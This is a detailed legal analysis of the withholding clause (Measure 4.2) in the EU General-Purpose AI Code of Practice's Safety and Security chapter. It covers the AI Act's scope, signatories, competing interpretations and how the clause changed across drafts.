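# Obligations to withhold or restrict models under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

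## What the Code is and whom it binds

A company that has signed the Safety and Security chapter of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice may proceed with one of its most capable AI models only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks (roughly, its dangers to the public at large) are acceptable. Otherwise, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

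That passage is Measure 4.2 of the chapter, the withholding clause. Signing the Code is voluntary, so the clause's force depends largely on the law behind it, the EU AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. The Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the rules also cover companies based outside the EU.

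The Act states these duties briefly, and the Code is meant to fill in the detail. According to the European Commission's press release *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (10 July 2025), which accompanied the final text, 13 independent experts wrote the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern every provider of a general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security chapter concerns only providers of models in the class the Act regulates most strictly.

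### Models with systemic risk

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model belongs to that class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks. It also belongs if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), unless its provider shows otherwise. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can do this by demonstrating from the model's actual capabilities that it presents no systemic risk despite its training compute.

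Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines these terms. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. A systemic risk is a risk specific to such capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on the model. The impact must come from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Help with making biological weapons is a standard example.

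The definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, but the presumption uses a fixed compute figure. Read literally, the definition means that a model that led the field in 2024 stops having high-impact capabilities once much better ones exist, even though it still exceeds the compute figure. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter complained about this mismatch in a statement that appears with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, set up a quick and reliable way of contesting the presumption, or look at measures other than compute.

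The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* says the initial threshold should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and Article 51 lets the Commission adjust it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. A May 2026 copy of the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. The consolidated Act of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

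So the withholding clause may cover many models that are far from the frontier, as long as their providers have signed. The chapter's recitals soften this somewhat by making the required scrutiny proportionate to the risk. A signatory with an unremarkable model just over the threshold should need only a short argument, but it still has to make that argument or rebut the presumption.

### What the Act itself requires

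Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives providers of models in this class four duties beyond those that apply to every general-purpose model. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The withholding clause elaborates the fourth duty, which is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including those that may stem from the model's development, placing on the market or use.

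The explicit rule that a company must first determine whether a model's risks are acceptable, and proceed only if they are, comes from the Code. Article 55 of the Act does not mention acceptable risk or tell providers to hold a model back. It seems reasonable to infer an obligation to withhold from the duty to mitigate, because for some risks the only mitigation that works is not releasing the model. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found the Act relatively vague on how providers should carry out their Article 55 duties, and gave "assess and mitigate" as its example.

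### What a signature does

Article 55(2) of the Act allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the four duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators start by assuming it has met the obligations the standard covers. Article 55(2) attaches no such presumption to a code.

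Signatories can use the Code's measures to demonstrate compliance, but get no legal presumption of conformity from doing so (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Code's statement of objectives, which Alexander Zacherl reproduces in an online edition, says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory could therefore follow every measure and, at least in principle, still breach Article 55. Some commentators have blurred this point; CSET's explainer, for instance, treats a presumption of conformity as the main incentive to sign.

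According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance with the Act. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they demonstrated compliance in other ways. The Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) adds that enforcement for signatories will focus on monitoring whether they adhere to the Code. This is probably the most important practical effect of signing for the withholding clause, Measure 4.2, because the AI Office will check adherence to it even though no article of the Act contains it.

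As adopted in 2024, the Act allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" within the Union. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* reports that the Code acquired general validity through its endorsement, but also describes it as not legally binding. The Commission itself describes the Code only as an adequate voluntary tool. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first set of amendments to the Act, removed the option of general validity by replacing the relevant paragraph. Under the current text of the EU AI Act's *Article 56*, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, taking utmost account of the Board's opinion, and publishes its assessment of the code's adequacy. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, Article 56 still allows the Commission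 to lay down common rules, which would bind all providers.

A signatory that ignored the withholding clause would therefore not automatically have broken the law, because the clause is not a statutory ban. But it would lose its simplest way of showing that it had complied with the law, and would have to explain to the Commission how it had mitigated a risk that its own assessment had not found acceptable.

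A provider that does not sign still has all four duties. Article 55(2) requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Latham & Watkins say that in practice the provider has to explain to the AI Office how its own measures achieve compliance. It need not adopt Measure 4.2 or anything worded like it, but the Commission has already accepted the Code as one way to mitigate risks adequately, and the Code includes a rule against proceeding when risks are not acceptable. CSET regards the Code as a useful signal of the depth and rigour that a company taking another route may have to match.

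### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews on 1 August 2025 that the Code had about 26 initial signatories. A September 2026 copy of the European Commission's page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, LINAGORA, Pleias, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The Commission does not explain the drop there.

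xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is a special case. It signed the Safety and Security chapter alone, and must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright obligations. For present purposes it is a signatory like any other, since the withholding clause is in the chapter it accepted.

Meta is the best-known company that has not signed the Code. CSET noted in July 2025 that Meta had announced it would not sign, and Meta was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. Any of these companies that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market must still meet all the Article 55 duties, but cannot rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance.

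Measure 4.2 currently affects fewer companies than the 21 on the list. Many of them are small or specialised firms, and a signatory with no model in the systemic-risk class has nothing to apply the measure to. Article 56 lets such firms adhere only to the obligations that cover all general-purpose models. The measure clearly applies to companies at the frontier. The chairs of the drafting groups named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as models in the class, and CSET's examples include xAI's Grok 3. All four developers have signed, so the measure covers much of the frontier outside China, with the obvious exception of Meta.

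### On and off the market

The withholding clause relies on terms from EU product law that are narrower than their everyday meanings. Article 3 defines four of them.

| Term | Meaning in the Act | Defined for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making available on the market | Supply for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free | AI systems and general-purpose models |
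| Placing on the market | The first making available on the EU market | AI systems and general-purpose models |
| Withdrawal | Any measure to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available | AI systems only |
| Recall | Any measure to get a system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable its use | AI systems only |

A company places a given model on the market only once. Any later supply of that model counts as making it available, so a duty phrased in terms of making available can apply long after launch. Free supply also counts if it is part of a commercial activity, so a company that offers a model's weights for free download may well be making the model available. The rules also cover models that a provider builds into its own product. The European Commission cites Recital 97 of the Act on this point, and the *General FAQ* on its guidelines extends the rules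 to models integrated into AI systems. Both market terms cover only the EU market, so releasing a model solely in the United States does not count as making it available.

As the last column of the table shows, the Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, while Measure 4.2 directs signatories to withdraw or recall a model. Under the Act, an AI system takes inputs and produces outputs, as a chatbot or coding agent does, and the model is the trained component inside it. The natural solution is to apply the Act's definitions to models, so that withdrawing a model means no longer supplying it, and recalling it means taking back or disabling what users already have. However, Article 3 refers to recalling a system from deployers, a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. It would be strange if the recall of a consumer chatbot's model did not cover consumers.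 The chapter's instruction to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, favours a broader reading that includes them.

### When the duties apply

The obligations for general-purpose models, including Article 55, took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as a grace period for providers to work with the AI Office. The Commission's enforcement powers, including requiring a recall and imposing fines, began on 2 August 2026.

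The Digital Omnibus left that start date unchanged when it entered into force six days earlier, on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The postponement that drew the most attention applies to high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes tools for screening job applicants.

A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. The three models that the chairs gave as examples were all on the EU market when the Code came out in July 2025, so the 2027 deadline applies to them. Any model placed on the market since August 2025, including their successors, has had to meet Article 55 from the day of its release.

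## What the withholding clause says

The withholding clause is in Commitment 4 of the Safety and Security chapter. Under Measure 4.1, signatories set acceptance criteria and judge each model by them. Under Measure 4.2, they decide "whether or not to proceed" based on that judgment. The European Commission's text of Measure 4.2 contains a condition, a duty to act if the condition is not met, and a list of three steps.

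### A condition on proceeding

Under the opening sentence, signatories "will only proceed" with the development, making available on the market or use of a model if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". A favourable finding is therefore a precondition, so a signatory may not proceed if it has found a risk unacceptable, has not finished its assessment or has inconclusive test results.

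The next sentence confirms this, because its duty applies when risks are "not determined to be acceptable", which covers more than risks that a signatory has determined to be unacceptable. Measure 3.5, on monitoring models after release, uses the narrower form when it refers to information on whether a risk "could be determined to not be acceptable". That contrast may be an accident of drafting. The reporting rules are better evidence that the determination must come before launch, even though part of the paperwork can come after it. A signatory may send the AI Office its full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, but it must still send an interim report without delay, and that report must justify why the risks are acceptable.

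Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to determine whether each systemic risk it has identified is acceptable, and whether the overall risk is too, so a model with an acceptable cyber risk and an unresolved biological risk does not pass. The chapter's glossary adds that "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards. A signatory therefore cannot assess only the version it plans to sell. The entry also allows "model" to mean particular versions where the context requires, so a signatory could presumably hold back one version and sell a better protected one.

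The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a signatory can judge a model's risk "acceptable" even if the model could do serious damage, as long as it judges the damage unlikely enough. The condition depends on the signatory's determination rather than on the actual risk, so a signatory that applies its criteria properly but gets the answer wrong has still met it. As CSET pointed out, providers choose their own level of acceptable risk, although they have to choose it in advance. A signatory with lax criteria could therefore meet the condition easily.

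The glossary has no entry for "proceed", which could mean entering a new stage, such as a launch, or carrying on. Carrying on fits the rest of the measure better, because the listed responses include withdrawal and recall, which make sense only for a model that has already been released. Measure 4.2 also refers to making a model available, whereas Article 55 of the Act refers to placing it on the market. Making available includes later supply, which supports the same reading. The glossary defines "use" as use by the signatory or by other actors, so the condition covers a company's own staff as well as its customers.

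### Risks that will soon be unacceptable

The second sentence also requires Signatories to act when it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the risks will soon no longer qualify as acceptable. They must take appropriate measures so that the risks "are and will remain acceptable prior to proceeding".

The second sentence narrows what the opening sentence seems to allow. Suppose a signatory has found its new model acceptable as it stands but plans to connect it to powerful new tools a month after launch. Its tests suggest that with those tools the model would reach a risk tier for which the signatory has no safeguards ready. The opening sentence alone would let the signatory launch. The second requires it to deal with the problem first, for instance by building the safeguards or dropping the tools. The example is realistic, since Measure 7.6 lists access to additional tools, further training and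 more computing power during use among the changes that can undermine an earlier justification.

"Soon" has no definition either. Elsewhere in the chapter, signatories have to describe how they intend to develop a model over the next six months, and to consider how they expect to develop, supply and use their models over the next 12 months. Neither period applies to Measure 4.2, but both show how far ahead the drafters expected companies to look. "Reasonably foreseeable" is probably an objective test of what a competent provider should have foreseen, since otherwise a signatory could avoid the duty by not looking ahead.

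AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says companies must keep risks below thresholds they set beforehand. This describes the clause's second sentence better than the common view of it as a one-time check.

### The three steps

The words "in particular" introduce the three steps, and the word "and" joins them, so a signatory has to take all three:

1. It does not make the model available, restricts its availability (for example by changing licences or usage restrictions), withdraws it or recalls it, "as necessary".
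2. It implements safety mitigations, security mitigations or both.
3. It conducts another round of risk identification, risk analysis and acceptance determination.

If the new round of assessment in the third step does not end in a favourable finding, the duty applies again. The measure sets no limit on the number of rounds and no deadline for a signatory to clear a model or abandon it. A new round can reuse any part of the earlier assessment that is still appropriate. It may still take a while, because the chapter treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluation methods.

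The steps overlap because Measure 5.1 gives staged access as an example of a safety mitigation, such as limiting a model to vetted users or initially keeping its parameters off the internet. A signatory that limits a model to vetted users would therefore be both restricting its availability and implementing a mitigation.

The four responses in the first step differ widely in severity. Changing a licence may be a small burden for a company, while a recall could disable products that other firms have built on the model. The words "or" and "as necessary" leave the choice to the signatory, so an unfavourable finding does not automatically lead to a ban. But the choice has to serve the aim stated in the sentence before the list, that the risks are and remain acceptable. A signatory does not have to recall a model if new licence terms are enough, but they are not enough if it has good reason to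 think that the likely misusers will ignore them.

The list closely follows a power in the AI Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 93*. The Commission may ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". Under Measure 4.2, a signatory takes these steps without waiting for a request. The measure also adds the option of not making the model available in the first place, which Article 93 does not name.

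It is unclear whether a signatory could decide that none of the four responses is necessary. The parallel with Article 93 offers some support for that reading, because the qualifying words there govern whether the Commission acts at all. The question matters mainly for models already on sale, since the opening sentence prevents the release of any others.

The condition in the opening sentence refers to both development and use, but all four responses in the first step concern supply. The list does not mention pausing a training run or stopping employees from using a model. Commentators differ on whether the condition covers development. CSET applies it to release, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a law article, describes Commitment 4 as a duty to restrict or refrain from deployment and then reassess. The Future of Life Institute's overview applies the condition to development as well.

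The overview is closer to the text. "In particular" normally introduces examples or a minimum, so the general duty to take appropriate measures extends beyond the list. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. If pausing a training run were the only effective measure, the general duty would cover it. However, the list contains four market responses and none for development, and a company that wanted to keep training would cite that omission.

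### What the recitals add

Some disagreement about the clause is likely. Christoph Winter, who directs the Institute for Law & AI and edits a Cambridge commentary on the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, has said that many of the Act's most consequential provisions allow more than one reasonable interpretation. The Code borrows much of the Act's vocabulary and leaves several of its own terms undefined.

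The chapter opens with ten recitals, labelled (a) to (j) (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). In EU law, recitals can help interpret an ambiguous provision, but they cannot override clear wording. The chapter's phrasing fits this, since signatories only "recognise" the recitals but "commit" to the commitments.

Recital (i) is the most important recital for Measure 4.2. It calls for interpreting every commitment and measure in light of the objective "to assess and mitigate systemic risks", and describes this approach as particularly important because AI develops so fast. It does not mention the Code's other aims of supporting innovation and improving the EU's internal market. It therefore favours readings that leave fewer gaps, such as interpreting "proceed" to include continued supply. A restriction that removes the danger serves the objective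 as well as a recall does, so the recital does not always favour the harshest response. Recital (f) supports the same conclusion, because it encourages targeted methods that reduce a risk while preserving useful capabilities, such as biosecurity safeguards that do not unduly limit biomedical work.

Recital (i) also links the chapter's interpretation to any AI Office guidance on the Act. The European Commission said its guidelines would settle when a model is general-purpose, when it carries systemic risk and who counts as its provider, none of which concerns withholding. A shared reading of the withholding clause is more likely to come from the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories have set up, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code coherently.

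A company that wants to release a model is more likely to cite proportionality. This principle, in Recital (c), comes from Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which requires measures for managing systemic risk to be proportionate to the risks and take their severity and probability into account. Under the recital, this means only that the degree of scrutiny, especially the detail of documentation and reporting, should match the risk. It does not support treating an unacceptable risk as acceptable because a delay would be expensive.

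The general EU principle of proportionality goes further. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain that an EU measure has to be suitable, necessary and balanced. Several of them work at the AI Office, but they wrote in a personal capacity, about which model evaluations a regulator may require. On their account, a measure is necessary if no less restrictive means would be equally effective. This test would give "as necessary" in Measure 4.2 a fairly definite meaning, namely the mildest response that makes the risk acceptable. The balance requirement is less helpful to a reluctant company. It rules out burdens that clearly outweigh their benefits, but a signatory that has not found its own model's risks acceptable would have trouble arguing that holding the model back brings too little benefit.

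Recital (g) concerns precaution and singles out risks for which scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". A signatory whose tests were inconclusive is in this situation, so the recital supports treating uncertainty as a reason to hold back. However, it specifies only that signatories should extrapolate current trends when they identify risks, and it gives no guidance on how sure they must be before they accept one. Mougan and colleagues apply the principle more broadly, arguing that when regulators weigh the burden of further evaluations, they should give great weight to the need to continue until there is adequate confidence in the risk estimate.

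### A strict and a lenient reading

On a strict reading, a signatory without a favourable determination may not train, supply or use the model until it passes a new round of assessment. On a lenient reading, the clause requires the signatory to manage risk in good faith. The signatory must respond to an unfavourable finding, but it can keep supplying the model while it adds safeguards, and it can decide that limiting the model's availability on the market is unnecessary.

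For a new model that is ready for launch, the strict reading is clearly right. The words "only" and "prior to proceeding" are hard to read any other way, and Measure 1.2 separately requires a full assessment before a signatory places a model on the market. For deliberate changes to a released model, Measure 7.6 similarly requires the signatory to finish the full assessment before it makes the change available. The best evidence for the lenient reading here is the summary of the process in Measure 1.2, which describes the response to an unfavourable finding as mitigation and reassessment and omits the market responses. But the same summary refers to Measure 4.2 for the details, so it is hardly a reason to ignore them.

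The strict reading works badly for development because it would require a favourable finding about a model before training begins, when there is nothing to test. Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment only before market placement and after certain later events, with lighter tests during training. The lenient reading fails because it gives no effect to the word "development", which appears in both Commitment 4 and Measure 4.2. A workable compromise is that training may begin without a determination, but a signatory whose tests during training reveal an unacceptable risk must take appropriate measures before continuing.

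The hardest case is a model already on sale. If a signatory relied on a popular model's refusals to help with biological weapons when it found the model acceptable, someone might later publish a method for getting past them. Under the strict reading, the signatory would then have to stop supply at once, because its finding would no longer have a sound basis. Other parts of the chapter suggest it would have more time. Measure 7.6 allows "a reasonable amount of time" to update a Model Report when outside events undermine its justification. The chapter also allows signatories to skip parts of the assessment for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one. If the earlier model stops qualifying as a safe point of comparison, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the missing parts. These periods would make little sense if every such setback halted supply immediately.

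So the signatory in the example probably has some time to investigate, and its earlier determination presumably stands until it reaches a new one. "Reasonable" should mean a short time when the danger is a biological weapon. If the signatory reassesses the model and still cannot determine that the risks are acceptable, it cannot keep offering the model on the same terms while it works on a fix, because that would be proceeding without the determination that the opening sentence requires. It could withdraw the model or restrict access, for instance to vetted customers, if it can determine that the risks of the restricted version are acceptable.

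## How the clause changed across the drafts

The drafters published three drafts of the Code before the final text. In the first two, a signatory had to write its own conditions for not proceeding with a model. The final text allows a signatory to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024 (CSIS, *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*). The second draft followed on 19 December 2024 (European Commission, 2025), the third on 11 March 2025 (LexisNexis, 2025), and the final text on 10 July 2025.

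| Text | Provision | How the signatory decides | What follows if the risk is too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First draft | Measure 14 | By a process for deciding "whether to proceed or not" | It stops under its own conditions, but may resume with better safeguards or a cost-benefit analysis |
| Second draft | Commitment 13 | By a process for deciding "whether and how to proceed" | It stops under its own conditions, and resumes after adding safeguards and reassessing |
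| Third draft | Commitment II.5 | It compares the risks with its acceptance criteria "to inform the decision" | It takes "appropriate steps" to make the risk acceptable, then reassesses |
| Final text | Measure 4.2 | It will "only proceed" if it has determined that the risks are acceptable | It withholds or restricts the model as necessary, adds mitigations and reassesses |

### Conditions of the company's own choosing

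Measure 14 of the first draft mostly required signatories to plan. Each signatory had to describe in its Framework the conditions under which it would not continue developing or deploying a model, and those under which it would withdraw or delete an existing one. Signatories were to apply these conditions after putting their safeguards in place, so they could still develop or deploy a model that was dangerous only without safeguards.

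Measure 14 did not limit what the conditions could be, so a signatory could have complied by writing very permissive ones. Measure 12 set a loose minimum by requiring the signatory to choose safeguards designed to keep risk below an "intolerable" level. But the signatory also decided what was intolerable, and the drafters were unsure where that level should be. In a list of open questions, they asked readers what the tiers of severity should be and whether a consensus on them was forming.

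The first draft also let a signatory describe conditions for continuing when it would otherwise have had to stop, an option that no later text kept. The drafters' two examples were better safeguards and "the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis". A company could therefore have released a model whose risk it had itself classed as too high, by arguing that the benefits were greater. It would have had to include the analysis in its report on the model, but Measure 14 did not require anyone outside the company to agree with it.

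The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) closed that loophole five weeks later. Under Commitment 13, a signatory that had decided not to proceed could reverse that decision only through a process that included appropriate safeguards and any assessments needed to show that the risk was below an unacceptable level. This was probably the most important change to the clause before the final text, but the drafters did not list it among the major changes in their explanatory note.

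In other respects, Commitment 13 kept the approach of Measure 14 and added detail. The signatory still wrote its own conditions for not proceeding, but these now had to cover cases where its safeguards could not keep a risk below the unacceptable level, and cases where the risk was already below that level but the signatory had not mitigated it appropriately. The signatory also had to explain in its Framework how it would escalate such decisions internally, including to its management body.

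For models already in use, the signatory had to describe a process for "de-deploying" the model and falling back on another. The drafters exempted openly released models, presumably because a company cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. They also removed the first draft's reference to deleting a model.

Commitment 13 also introduced staged deployment, requiring a signatory to say in its Framework whether and how it would release models in stages. Examples included limiting access to vetted users, starting with a closed release before any open one, and keeping the ability to restrict access later.

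### From a plan to a duty to act

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) merged Commitment 13 with a separate commitment on evaluating risk. The resulting Commitment II.5 introduced the name "systemic risk acceptance determination". It also added duties to act, whereas Commitment 13 had mainly required signatories to describe what they would do. If a signatory deemed a risk unacceptable, it had to take appropriate steps to bring the risk to an acceptable level, then repeat the risk analysis and determination before proceeding.

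On the better reading, the third draft already prevented a company from launching a model that it had found unacceptable. Measure II.5.2 had the heading "Not proceeding where systemic risk is deemed unacceptable" and required the new determination before the company went ahead. The opening of Commitment II.5 was weaker, committing signatories to compare a model's risks with their acceptance criteria and to use the comparison "to inform the decision" on whether to proceed. Read alone, that would have let a company consider the comparison alongside its revenue or its rivals' launch dates and then release the model anyway.

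The draft was much less clear about other cases. The duty in Measure II.5.2 began when a signatory deemed a risk unacceptable, so a company with inconclusive tests could say it had made no such finding. For a model already on the market, the options were to restrict, withdraw or recall it, or to "otherwise address the systemic risks". A company could have relied on that last option to keep supplying a model on the same terms while it worked on a fix, as long as it could call the work an appropriate step. The measure also required the company to follow at least the relevant steps in its own Framework.

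The third draft's most explicit provisions concerned development. Measure II.1.2 required the Framework to detail the steps for stopping the development, supply or use of a model where necessary. Measure II.2.2 also required signatories to have procedures for identifying changes in risk during training "which warrant pausing development" for further assessment. In the final text, Measure 1.2 still requires lighter tests at chosen points in the model's lifecycle, but neither it nor Measure 4.2 mentions a pause.

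### "Only proceed"

The largest change came between March and July 2025. In the final text by Samwald and colleagues, signatories decide whether to proceed "based on" the acceptance determination, and Measure 4.2 allows them to proceed only if that determination is favourable. A signatory may still withhold an acceptable model for other reasons, such as the expense of running it, but it can no longer use commercial reasons to outweigh an unfavourable determination.

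The drafters also reversed how the clause treats uncertainty. Suppose a company's tests of whether its model can help people make biological weapons give contradictory results a week before launch. Under the third draft, but not the final text, the company could have argued that it had not deemed the risk unacceptable.

Another addition covers risks that a company can reasonably foresee will soon stop being acceptable. The third draft had a similar rule, but only for training. At each milestone, a signatory had to assess whether the model would foreseeably reach a risk tier without adequate safeguards before the next milestone, and if so put safeguards in place first. The drafters may have extended that rule to the whole clause, since "reasonably foreseeable" appears in both, but they did not explain where the addition came from.

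The drafters also tightened the list of responses. The third draft presented adding mitigations and keeping a model off the market as alternatives, and only as examples. The final text requires signatories to add mitigations, reassess the risk, and limit the model's market availability as necessary, without the option to "otherwise address" the risk.

The third draft referred repeatedly to the "first or ongoing" making available of a model. The final text drops "first or ongoing", but this probably changed nothing because the AI Act's definition of making available already covers later supply.

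### Benefits and outside approval

The second draft still contained a milder version of the cost-benefit idea. Measure 11.2, on the quality of safeguards, encouraged signatories to consider "any benefits lost by the implementation of mitigations". Because it concerned the choice of safeguards, a company could have cited it to justify a less disruptive filter, but hardly to justify releasing a model with an unacceptable risk. The third draft dropped this sentence but kept the adjacent statement that state-of-the-art safeguards need not always reduce every risk as far as possible. In the final chapter, the cost-benefit idea remains mainly in the recital that encourages targeted safeguards which preserve useful capabilities.

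The first draft also required a signatory to say in its Framework when its decisions would "have input or require authorisation from external actors", such as the AI Office. This was a disclosure rule, but a company could have read it as a step towards licensing. The second draft stated that signatories did not need outside involvement or authorisation and only had to disclose whether there was any. The drafters said they had made this clearer in response to feedback, and they tied the rule to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made voluntarily at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

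Providers had a related worry that the first draft's proposals on external risk assessment could lead to "a de facto pre-approval regime". According to the drafters' note in the European Commission's second draft, other stakeholders continued to stress the importance of mandatory external testing before deployment. In response, the drafters limited the requirement for external assessment to specified cases, made the results due at deployment rather than before it, and allowed providers to disagree with the assessors.

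The final text keeps the disclosure rule but drops the explicit reassurance. A signatory must describe in its Framework whether outside actors, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed and, if so, by what process. It must also state in the Model Report whether such input informed the decision about that model. A signatory can still answer "no". None of the four texts required a company to get anyone's permission to release a model, so the much stricter rule in the final text still depends on the company's own finding.

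### The reasons on record

The drafters received 354 survey submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. They explained many of their changes in notes, but the notes contain little about this clause. For the second draft, they reported requests for more detail on what a decision process should include, besides the clarification about outside input. For the third, they said they had renamed the commitment to avoid confusion with the technical evaluation of models, and had merged the two commitments to streamline the process.

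The chairs published no comparable notes with the final text. Their statement, issued the day the Commission published the text, refers to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but does not connect either to Measure 4.2. Any explanation of why "inform" became "only proceed" is therefore an inference.

The drafters most likely saw the new wording as a clarification. In their note on Commitment II.5, they had already described development and deployment decisions as "taken based on that comparison", which is close to the final wording and firmer than the commitment itself. The heading of Measure II.5.2 also supports this reading. They had also warned that the third draft did not yet have the clarity they expected of the final version.

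Another possible explanation, compatible with the first, is that the general rule replaced text the drafters were removing. The third draft required each company to write out its conditions for stopping, and the final text does not. Without either the conditions or a general rule, the chapter would have had no clear link between an unfavourable finding and a decision to stop.

Stakeholders told the drafters that many factors can inform a deployment decision, and in response the drafters narrowed the reasons that a company had to give in its Model Report. The same feedback may explain why the third draft used the soft verb "inform" in Commitment II.5, although the drafters did not say so.

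### What companies asked for

A group of model providers jointly objected to the second draft in *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which appears in the German parliament's lobby register. They called much of the draft overly prescriptive and asked the drafters to remove or weaken many of its measures. They described giving outside evaluators deep access to a model's internals as "a red line". But they did not object to Commitment 13, on not proceeding, which their comments skip.

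This does not show that the companies supported Commitment 13. They noted that the paper might not cover every company's views, and the commitment required little of them beyond describing their own decision process. They had more to lose from the measures they did object to. The drafters gave way on several of these in the third draft, including re-running evaluations every six months.

The providers did object to related rules. They thought rules for companies that deploy a model internally were disproportionate, and they opposed fixed milestones for assessing a model during training. The drafters made the milestones more flexible but went against the providers on internal deployment. Commitment II.5 explicitly covered the "use" of a model as well as its supply, and so does Measure 4.2.

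The paper also records the companies' understanding that the third draft would closely resemble the final version. That turned out to be wrong for this clause. When the companies commented, the drafters had not yet proposed a direct duty to act, let alone the rule in Measure 4.2.

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing open models, responded to the third draft in *EU AI Act* (2025). It welcomed Measure II.1.2 for making companies' release decisions more transparent. Its main complaint was about the four risks that every provider had to assess. It accepted that developers could measure and mitigate the risk of cyberattacks, but argued that there was no established scientific way to show due diligence on the other three: harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

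The complaint matters more under the final clause than it did under the third draft. A rule that requires developers to determine that risks are acceptable before proceeding would stop a small developer that cannot show this, even if its model is harmless. Hugging Face proposed moving the three disputed risks to a list of optional ones. Even without that change, the final chapter's lighter scrutiny for lower-risk models should often let their developers show that the risks are acceptable without settling the scientific dispute.

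### A firmer rule with a less definite line

The drafters strengthened the rule on proceeding but loosened the requirements for deciding when a risk is too high. The second draft required signatories to define an unacceptable tier for every systemic risk they identified. Where possible, they had to place their tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" and follow any AI Office guidance on what level of risk is unacceptable. That would have made it harder for one company to adopt much laxer limits than its competitors.

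In the European Commission's third draft, the drafters made tiers compulsory only for the four selected risks, because stakeholders had said that tiers might not suit other risks. They also removed the common scale, which they said contradicted the freedom to define tiers in different ways. They kept the unacceptable tier and gave concrete examples. In one, a model reaches the unacceptable tier for cyber offence when it can fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. Before the model reaches that tier, the developer needs security that meets the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The drafters noted that such security did not yet exist, so a company that adopted the example would have had to keep its models below the tier until it did.

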